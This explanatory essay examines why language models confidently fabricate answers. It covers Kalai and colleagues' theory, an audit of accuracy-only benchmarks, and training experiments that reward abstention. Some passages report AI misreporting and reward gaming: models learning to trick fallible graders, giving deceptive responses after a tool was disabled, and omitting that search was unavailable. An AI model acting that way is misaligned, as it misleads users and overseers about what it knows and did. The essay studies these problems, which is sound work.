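# Commercial pressure on AI hallucination and the incentives that reward confident guessing

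## What confident fabrication is and who has a stake in it

Large language models, the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from huge quantities of text to write text of their own. Much of what they write is accurate, but sometimes a model presents a plausible false statement as true, which researchers call a *hallucination*. A lawyer who files a precedent invented by a model can be fined, and a shop whose chatbot makes up a refund policy may have to honour it. But most of the tests on which developers compete give no credit for "I don't know", and many customers may prefer an assistant that always has an answer.

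*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of confident fabrication. In May 2025, the researchers asked three popular models for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Kalai, the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama gave a title about algorithms for playing games, MIT, 2007. All three titles and years are wrong; Kalai finished in 2001.

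Nothing in these replies would warn a reader who did not already know the answer. Each has the parts of a real citation, in good English, with no "I think" or "possibly". The reader can catch the error only by looking up the dissertation, which is the work they hoped to avoid. A vaguer reply ("something on machine learning, around 2000") would have been true and misled nobody. Kalai and his co-authors compare the models to students bluffing on a written exam, who tend to write "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". A *confident fabrication* is a hallucination that shows no sign of doubt, and the best-known kind is an invented court case with a full citation.

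Researchers define hallucination, the wider term, differently. Some include errors that contradict the user's prompt. For example, when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, a model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) counts only confident errors, and treats a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis the user can check. Under this definition, a model can hallucinate less without learning new facts if its wording starts to reflect its uncertainty.

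The simplest alternative to fabrication is *abstention*, which means declining to answer by saying "I don't know" or asking for more information. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and another said it was an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange. A good human assistant would have asked where the letters came from.

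Knowing when to abstain depends partly on *calibration*, the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. But calibration alone is not enough to identify which answers to distrust. Yona and her co-authors give the example of a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

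Abstention works well only if a model's confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and current methods are mediocre at separating the two. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong. To bring its error rate down to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. They set the model's ability to separate right from wrong near the bottom of the range in published studies; at the top of that range, the loss was still about 28%. OpenAI correctly argues in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. But if the simulation is anywhere near right, abstaining also loses enough correct answers that a developer with paying customers will notice.

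### How an assistant is made

Developers build an assistant in stages, and a reward for guessing can enter at several of them.

In the first stage, *pretraining*, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. No one labels the statements true or false, so the network gets only examples of what people write. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so the network makes fewer errors in them as it grows, but birthdays follow no such pattern. The network must still assign probabilities to the words that could follow "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", and a date fits much better than an admission of ignorance. Pretraining therefore pushes the network towards plausible text. It doesn't reward guessing as such, but it would produce some false statements even if the training text contained none.

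*Post-training* then turns the raw model into an assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model (the *reward model*) to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Kalai and colleagues list this among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Its weakness is that raters cannot always check the answers. Someone who has never heard of Adam Kalai can judge between two dissertation titles, or between a title and an admission of not knowing, by little more than tone and detail. User preferences can also shape a product after launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, the company continuously trained the component that decides which version of GPT-5 handles a question,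 partly on which responses users preferred and partly on measured correctness.

Another part of post-training is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, code or factual questions. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so what the model learns depends on the grading. *Accuracy-only scoring* gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper he co-wrote, Santosh Vempala argues that treating abstentions and wrong answers equally destroys whatever calibration pretraining had produced. OpenAI similarly warns in the GPT-5 card that a model may learn to be overconfident, or to trick a fallible grader, even when its internal reasoning indicates uncertainty.

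The developer can also reward a model for honestly admitting failure. OpenAI did this with gpt-5-thinking, its August 2025 reasoning model, on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible. When testers then disabled the browsing tool mid-task, they classed 11% of the model's responses as deceptive, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3. The two models differed in many other ways, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to the new reward.

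In the last stage, selection, a developer tries out many versions of a model and releases one, relying heavily on benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers also use these scores to choose data, architecture and algorithms long before release. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, even though o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong, while the newer model got 26% wrong and abstained on about half.

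Some leaderboards now count errors too. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on a knowledge test and 5% to avoiding hallucination on the same test, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Such figures matter to developers, as became clear in September 2026, when OpenAI took down and then republished its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) found that the new version had different evaluation results, which seemed to favour the model. OpenAI replied that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points.

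### What search and retrieval change

Many assistants can search the web or retrieve passages from a company's own documents before they answer, instead of relying on recall. This ought to help a great deal with citations. The statistical account of hallucination does not easily explain invented references, because a published work usually appears many times in the training text, on home pages, CVs and other people's reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network is a poor way to store such information compared with a database of titles. A search tool gives the model access to the database.

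Search does not end the problem. Some questions have no findable answer, such as the birthday of a person who never made it public. The assistant also has to search when it needs to and weigh what it finds against what it learned in training. Yona and colleagues argue that this takes the same awareness of uncertainty as abstaining. A model can also misstate a document it has just retrieved, and the search tool itself can fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which models were given tasks that would normally require a search while the search tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to mention in its final message that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra.

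Search is also on in some products and off in others. ChatGPT browses by default, but many businesses use OpenAI's models through its API without browsing, so a figure measured in one setting is weak evidence about the other.

### Three ways to count

Published "hallucination rates" measure different things. Suppose an assistant gets ten questions, each asking for one fact, and abstains on two. Its other eight replies each contain five claims, one answering the question and four giving background, for a total of 40 claims. Five replies have no errors. One gives the right answer but gets one background detail wrong. The other two give the wrong answer and contain five wrong claims between them.

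The last column of the table shows what happens if the assistant guesses on the two questions it had left unanswered, gets both wrong, and adds four true background claims to each guess.

| Measure | With two abstentions | With two wrong guesses instead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims as a share of all claims | 6 of 40 = 15% | 8 of 50 = 16% |
| Responses with at least one error | 3 of 10 = 30% | 5 of 10 = 50% |
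| Wrong answers as a share of responses that were not correct | 2 of 4 = 50% | 4 of 4 = 100% |

Guessing barely raises the share of wrong claims, because the response also contains many true background claims. The share of responses with an error is closer to what matters to a user who will act on the whole reply, though it tends to penalise long answers, which have more chances to be wrong.

The measure in the bottom row comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, the Artificial Analysis test that feeds the index above. The model has no web access and is told to answer only if confident. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partially correct and unattempted answers. Artificial Analysis' October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps that formula. The rate is a good way to isolate a model's habit of guessing,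 but it is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. In November 2025 GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% on this test, but it answered 39% of the questions correctly and only about 49% wrongly. A model with 95 right answers, 4 wrong ones and 1 abstention would have a rate of 80%.

For this reason the test also reports a *net score*, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, which is 40 for the assistant in the left-hand column. But a model that abstained on every question would get a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36 in the original results.

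OpenAI's GPT-5 card uses several of these definitions. For SimpleQA, it reports wrong answers as a share of all questions. For conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, it reports both the share of claims with any factual error and the share of responses with at least one major error. These two measures can rank models differently. In OpenAI's chart of the ChatGPT results, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o by claims (12.7% had errors, against 12.9%) but slightly worse by responses (22.0% had major errors, against 20.6%).

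The choice of questions can matter as much as the formula. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI tested its models on prompts chosen because they tend to produce errors, including conversations in which users had complained of a false statement. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not describe ordinary use. They can still show whether one model does better than another on the same prompts.

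### Who gains and who pays

Pressure to fabricate less comes from judges who sanction lawyers over invented citations, courts that may hold a company to what its chatbot told a customer, and business customers who can require reliability in a contract or switch to another supplier. Insurers can charge more to cover the risk or refuse to cover it, and a developer with low error rates can advertise them against its rivals. Accuracy-only tests and the leaderboards based on them push the other way, as do users and paid raters who like full, confident answers. Abstaining also hurts a developer commercially, because an assistant that keeps declining to answer looks less useful than a competitor that doesn't.

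The harm an error does depends on how the answer is used. Kalai and his co-authors contrast a made-up acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, adds the example of a wrong birthday, which is trivial in conversation but serious in a hospital that uses it to verify a patient's treatment. The user usually suffers first, through wasted time, a bad decision or a damaged reputation. The *deployer*, the business that puts the model in front of customers or uses it in its own work, may have to compensate customers or redo the work, and may lose those customers. The *developer*, which builds the model, bears little of the loss unless a court, a contract or a departing customer passes some of it back. Yet the developer's training largely determines how readily the model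 guesses, for the hospital and the casual user alike.

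## Why guessing pays: the theory and an audit of benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues give the most detailed account of why training produces guesses. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, works at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They released a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version with a new experiment in April 2026. They prove that a network pretrained to predict text will produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. They then use a simpler argument about scoring to explain why later training leaves so many falsehoods in place.

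### Sorting true from false

Recognising a right answer is usually easier than coming up with one, and the theorem makes this precise for language models. A pretrained network assigns a probability to every possible text, so anyone can use it to sort texts into true and false by picking a cutoff and counting everything above it as true. Kalai and colleagues prove that a network that sorts badly must also write falsehoods, at roughly twice the rate of its sorting errors.

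To state the result exactly, take all plausible texts and split them into a valid set V and a false set E. The *error rate* is the total probability that the network gives to texts in E, which is how often it would write something false if left to run. The sorting test draws half its items from the training text, which the theorem assumes is free of errors, and half at random from E. The cutoff is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false texts. The *misclassification rate* is the share of test items that the network puts on the wrong side of the cutoff. Then:

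error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is very small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, δ, measures how much the network's probabilities differ from those in the training text.

The factor of two comes from the two ways the network can missort a text. If it accepts a false text, it has given that text a probability above 1/|E|. That text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. If the network rejects a valid text, it has given that text too little probability. Apart from the two corrections, the missing probability goes to false texts.

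Suppose the only plausible texts are the 365 statements that a certain stranger was born on a given day of the year, and the true one was not in the network's training data. The network gives each statement a probability of 1/365. This is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the network classifies all of them as false, including the true one. It misclassifies only the valid half of the test, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. Twice that is 1, and subtracting 1/364 gives a minimum error rate of 99.7%. The network's actual error rate is 364 out of 365, also 99.7%.

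A network that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, which seems to contradict the formula. Vempala raises this objection himself in a short talk presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues. The formula accounts for such a network through δ, the gap between the total probability the network gives to texts above the cutoff and the share of the training text they make up. The silent network puts all its probability on a phrase that makes up little of what people write, so δ is close to 1 and the formula no longer guarantees any errors.

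Pretraining rules out the silent network because it trains a network to match text that people wrote. If the network gave the texts above the cutoff too much total probability, scaling down those probabilities would improve its predictions, and any network flexible enough to make that adjustment would learn to. So δ should be small by the end of pretraining. As support, the preprint reprints OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made it less so.

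Kalai and colleagues call δ a weak form of calibration, but the name can mislead because δ compares the model with its training text, while ordinary calibration compares it with the facts. An assistant that honestly says it doesn't know a birthday, where a newspaper would have printed the date, does badly on δ. This is why the *Nature* paper says that a well-aligned model *should* be poorly calibrated in this sense, and why the theorem applies only to pretrained networks. As Kalai and colleagues point out in the preprint, a database of fixed questions and answers, joined to a calculator and programmed to say "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

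### Facts that appear once

The theory also gives a number for facts that follow no pattern, building on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a collector has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species she hasn't caught is about 20%.

Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once. By the same reasoning, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will belong to people absent from the network's training text. The network cannot work out those dates, and it learned in pretraining to give dates about as often as people do. Kalai and colleagues conclude that it should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Country capitals, by contrast, appear repeatedly in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

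Kalai and colleagues give the proof in the supplement to the *Nature* article. The trained network cannot depend on dates it never saw, so they can treat those dates as if they were chosen at random after training. No sorter built from the network can then do better than a coin flip on them, and the main theorem converts this failure to sort into an error rate.

The exact bound subtracts further terms, which matter when the training set is small. If there are 364 possible wrong dates per person, δ is zero and 20% of facts appear once, the error rate must be at least about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million. Real training sets are far larger than either, but the number of examples about one kind of fact may not be.

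The supplement also describes a learner that does about as well as the bound allows. It memorises every date it has seen, abstains at the rate found in the training text, and otherwise guesses at random. It makes errors only about people it has never read about, and it gets the right date for someone whose birthday appeared once. So the share of facts that appear only once indicates how much is missing from the training text. It does not show which facts a model will get wrong, though the result is easy to read that way.

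Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, that there is one way to write each fact, and that the questions come from the same mix as the training examples. They argue that dropping any of these assumptions would tend to raise the error rate. They also assume that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. Dropping that assumption would tend to lower the error rate, because many real facts have some pattern that a network can use to beat chance. They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

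A network can missort because it lacks facts, but also because its design doesn't suit the task. Older language models, for instance, chose each word based only on the two words before it. Such a model gets the same input, "out of", whether the sentence began "She lost it and was completely" or "He lost it and was completely", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" and must be wrong at least half the time. Counting letters is hard for a similar reason, because language models process text in chunks that are usually longer than a letter. A better model can eliminate errors of this kind. The preprint notes that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spells out DEEPSEEK letter by letter and counts its Ds correctly, where the earlier DeepSeek-V3 failed.

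Kalai and colleagues put invented references in this group too, since few published works are one-off facts. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate. Important court cases are not one-off facts either, because later judgments, textbooks and law reports repeat their names. The most precise part of the theory therefore does little to explain the kind of fabrication that has caused lawyers the most trouble. Invented citations have to be explained by networks being poor databases, which Kalai and colleagues suggest but do not measure, and by whatever makes a model answer when it could have declined.

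### How accuracy-only scoring rewards a guess

Vempala says in his talk that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. According to the paper, hallucination persists because developers judge their models by accuracy.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the remaining 40, the first model abstains, while the second guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. Under accuracy-only scoring, the first gets 60 and the second gets 64, so the model that guessed ranks higher on the leaderboard.

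On any test with accuracy-only scoring, a model scores higher on average by answering than by abstaining. If its best answer has a probability p of being right, it earns p on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, and p is above zero however unsure the model is. Economists call answering a *dominant strategy* in this case because it is the best choice whatever the model believes. Kalai and colleagues describe their own proof as trivial in the preprint, but the result needs none of the idealisations behind the theorem about pretraining.

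The usual remedy is to take off points for errors. Let a wrong answer lose L points, while a correct one still earns 1 and an abstention 0. Answering now earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × L

which is better than nothing when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This is the *confidence threshold*, t. To go the other way and find the penalty that produces a chosen threshold, use L = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 75% therefore calls for a penalty of 3 (the preprint misprints it as 2).

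Take a model that is 30% sure of its answer:

| Penalty for an error (L) | Threshold (t) | Average score if it answers | Average score if it abstains | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0 | Abstain |

The scoring changes from row to row while the model's knowledge and confidence stay the same. For this model, guessing and abstaining have the same expected score at a penalty of 3/7, or about 0.43 points, so even a fairly mild penalty would make abstaining worthwhile.

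A tester can get the same effect by giving partial credit for abstentions. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Exams for people have long used one method or the other. The preprint lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the American Mathematics Competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE tests. The instructions for these exams state the penalty, so candidates can work out when a guess is worth the risk.

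Choosing the right penalty is hard because no single number suits both trivia questions and questions about medication. A net score sets L at 1, which rewards a model for answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues consider this arguably better than a threshold of zero, but not right for every use. They cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as a recent example of the score in use.

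The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, ranks outcomes without assigning them numbers (OpenAI, 2025). A confident right answer comes first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The *Nature* paper shortens this to correct, then no answer, then wrong. The ranking does not settle whether L should be 0.1 or 10, since either value would produce that order. It does rule out L = 0, which makes a wrong answer and no answer equally bad. So developers who train or choose a model purely for accuracy are optimising for something other than what OpenAI says it wants.

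### The audit of ten benchmarks

Whether this matters in practice depends on how the tests that developers care about are scored. Kalai and colleagues looked at four well-known leaderboards as they stood in June 2025, which covered ten different tests in all. Two of the leaderboards collect tests made by others. The Capabilities leaderboard of HELM, a Stanford project, has five tests, and the Open LLM Leaderboard on the Hugging Face website has six, with three tests appearing on both. The other two leaderboards each cover a single test. SWE-bench asks models to fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

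| Benchmarks | What earns points | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BIG-Bench Hard | Picking or writing the right option | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Matching the reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Picking the right option or matching the reference answer | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions, such as a minimum length | None |
| SWE-bench | A software patch that passes the tests | None |
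| WildBench | A grade from 1 to 10, given by a language model | Partial |

Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. WildBench, which uses real conversations with chatbots, gives a little, but perhaps less than it gives for making something up. Its grading instructions award 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way, which could well include a plain "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some problems, such as hallucinations.

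Several of the benchmarks also use a language model as the grader, and such graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, so a good bluff can earn full marks. Humanity's Last Exam publishes a calibration error for each model, above 70% for most of them, but Kalai and colleagues show that this cannot make up for the lack of a penalty for wrong answers. A model that reports 0% confidence in every answer has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible error if they are all correct.

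Developers pay attention to these tests. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results for most of the same ones. But ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the researchers picked them for influence rather than at random. HELM contains hundreds of other tests, some of which reward abstaining. In a question from one test, on social bias, a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of a bombing, and the model has to identify who likely planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The audit is also a year and a half old. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025, and the Artificial Analysis index, which gives some weight to avoiding hallucination, was not among the four.

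I would also be careful about what a test like GPQA can explain.

The audit assumes that guessing among four options in a physics exam makes a model more likely to invent a court case in a chat, though the two behaviors are very different.

A test of short factual questions comes closer to the behaviour at issue. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's published results put o4-mini slightly ahead of its more cautious successor on accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues found the same when they ran the comparison again through a third-party service:

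| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to make its best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models were told that only correct answers counted, their ranking reversed. GPT-5-mini could answer slightly more questions correctly, but it had scored lower before because it abstained more often.

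The figures also suggest that the model had chosen well when to abstain. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100, getting roughly 6 more right and 56 more wrong. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had first declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. Even 43% is below the 50% threshold set by a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, so by that standard the model was guessing too often even before it was told to guess.

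### What happens when the test states its scoring

GPT-5-mini's change of rank illustrates the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose. They call a question *open rubric* if it states how errors and abstentions will be scored. A model can then guess on an exam that rewards guessing and abstain elsewhere, as people do. Kalai and colleagues want developers to state the scoring in the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards, because separate hallucination tests have attracted little attention.

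To see how this might change a developer's choices, they asked whether a simple method of reducing hallucination would raise or lower a model's score. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and if they don't, the user gets "I don't know". The idea is that a model will tend to repeat a fact it has learned, while its inventions will vary between attempts.

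In February 2026 the researchers tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each cell in the table shows the result without the consistency check, then the result with it. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the published scores by subtraction, so it may be off by a point.

| Model | Correct, scoring not stated | Wrong, scoring not stated | Correct, told to guess | Net score, told that abstaining earns half credit |
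|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 14 → 17 |

When the scoring was unstated, the check greatly reduced errors, by about two thirds for three of the four models. It also lowered every model's accuracy somewhat, so a developer who looked only at accuracy, in the first column, would leave the check out.

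Yet the check improves the score if wrong answers carry even a moderate penalty. For GPT-5, it removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions, so it raises the score when the penalty for an error is more than about a quarter of a point. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so the break-even penalty is about half a point. Both thresholds are well below the net score's penalty of 1 point.

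When the questions stated the scoring, the check improved every model's score at every penalty the researchers tried, including zero. At zero, however, the models were told always to guess, so a method that makes them abstain would not help. The researchers instead had each model pick the better of its two answers, and the small gains in the "told to guess" column come from that method. These gains show that a developer could build a checking step that helps under every stated rule, but not that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

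Including the scoring rule in the prompt also helped without the consistency check. When the prompt specified half credit for an abstention, GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22. Grok 4 gained about as much from the consistency check alone. The rule adds only a sentence to the prompt, while the check needs three calls to the model for every question.

But the models did not abstain nearly enough for the stated stakes, although in all cases but one they abstained more as the threshold rose. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check and would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the instructions had made clear that answering was worthwhile only with a more than 75% chance of being right.

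### From incentive to behaviour

People rarely tell an assistant how heavily a wrong answer should be penalized. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that ordinary tests, which leave the scoring unstated, are closer to real use. Unlike tests with open rubrics, such tests could in principle check whether a model recognizes, without being told, that a drug dose matters more than a film's release date. A business deploying a model is in a better position than a casual user, because the preprint's proposal allows the confidence threshold to go in the system message, which contains the business's standing instructions to the model. A law firm could ask for 95% confidence there. The results at high penalties suggest that the model would become more cautious but still fall short of the 95% standard.

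GPT-5-mini lost marks for its caution. An open rubric with no penalty for wrong answers prevents this, but it gives models no reason to be cautious. A leaderboard that told every model to guess and then ranked them by accuracy would not measure how often they make things up in normal use. Only open rubrics with a penalty give models an incentive to abstain, and leaderboards would have to display those scores prominently.

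Another weakness is that the scoring recognises only three outcomes: correct, incorrect and abstaining. People can also hedge, as in "I think it's 1987, but check". Suppose, for illustration, that a right answer scores 0.8 points if hedged and 1 if not, while a wrong answer loses 0.5 points if hedged and 3 if not. A model should then abstain when it is less than about 38% sure, hedge between 38% and 93%, and answer plainly only above that. With only three outcomes and the same penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure should abstain, and the user would lose a useful lead.

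OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to express uncertainty in everyday phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", to give percentages only if someone requests them, and to be more cautious where an error could do serious harm. But a hedge does not excuse a wrong answer. In one example, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a 32-character string that a model can hardly guess. A wrong hash is a violation even with "I believe" in front of it, and a worse one without the hedge. Abstaining can also be a violation, as when a model refuses a competition problem because it is too hard. If the model tries the problem, fails and says so, the response has only minor issues. A benchmark that gave a fixed reward for any "I don't know" would not distinguish between these two responses. Kalai and colleagues say they deliberately kept the three outcomes simple, and that future tests should handle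 phrases like "I would guess".

The largest gap in the evidence is how developers responded to the incentive. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises accuracy and show that popular tests reward accuracy. They have no evidence from inside any company that someone rejected a more honest model because of its score, and Vempala called the original work "entirely theoretical". In a summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but that most encourage guessing. The argument is also convenient for a developer to make, since it places much of the blame on benchmarks that the whole industry shares.

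The paper's own data show that developers do not always follow the incentive to guess. With no instructions about scoring, Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the SimpleQA questions unanswered. When told to guess, it got 46% right instead of 37%, yet Anthropic released it with the more cautious default. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5-mini. By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 99% of the questions, and Grok 4 about 96%. The companies faced roughly the same leaderboards, so leaderboards alone cannot explain why their models differ so much. Each developer's training presumably accounts for a good part of the difference. Training otherwise identical models with and without a reward for abstaining would test this directly.

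## Training experiments: what models learn when guessing is rewarded or penalised

Several research groups have run versions of this experiment on open models, which anyone can download and train further. The researchers change what the training rewards, then count how often the model answers, makes mistakes and abstains.

### Rewarding only right answers

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A correct answer earned 1 and any other reply earned 0. The prompt invited the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but that reply also earned 0.

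The researchers then tested the models on questions that nobody could answer. Some were maths problems, many with essential information missing, and others were factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. All four models abstained less after training. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% before training and 8% after, and the other three ended at 1% or below. One model was given a problem about consecutive integers that no longer contained enough information to solve. It assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

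This comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training on 40,000 problems that were all solvable. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate rose from 0% to 79%. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the mix. Accuracy on solvable maths problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, though three of the models lost 7 to 10 points on a 40-question contest.

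The revised reward still gives no reward for abstaining on a solvable problem, however unsure the model is. Abstaining therefore has the higher expected reward only if the question is more likely to be unanswerable than the model's answer is to be right. A model that learned this rule perfectly could still invent the title of someone's dissertation, because that question has an answer. After training on maths, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions. However, all the answerable test questions were about maths, so the model may also decline factual questions that it could answer.

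*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in models that other people had trained, testing 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating her weight. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants they were built from, even in maths and science. This is weak evidence about rewards, because both reasoning models had learned by imitating other models' solutions.

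Their results for Tülu 3 are more useful, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, and those stages were much like a commercial assistant's. Abstention mostly improved as the model was trained on written examples and then on people's preferences between answers. It fell after reinforcement learning on maths and other tasks with checkable answers, which rewards only correctness. The pattern was similar at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The measurement is rough, since a small language model classified the replies as abstentions or not, and it agreed with human annotators on only 88% of a sample.

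### Adding a reward for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, changed only the score for an abstention. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on a set of factual questions, with this reward:

- right answer: +1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −1

A second copy of each model got −1 for abstaining as well, so abstaining was no better than being wrong.

In this training method, the model attempts each question several times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. For example, four attempts might produce one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention, with rewards of +1, −1, −1 and 0 and an average of −0.25. The abstention is 0.25 above average, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on such questions. If abstaining also scores −1, the average is −0.5, and training weakens the abstention as much as the wrong answers.

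With two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average under the first reward is +0.25. The abstention scores 0, which is below that average, so training makes abstaining less likely. Training reinforces abstaining only when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold implied by a penalty of 1.

The table gives the results as percentages of all questions, averaged over four test sets, with no documents to consult.

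| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama 8B, abstaining scores −1 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 8B, abstaining scores 0 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 7B, before training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen 7B, abstaining scores −1 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 7B, abstaining scores 0 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

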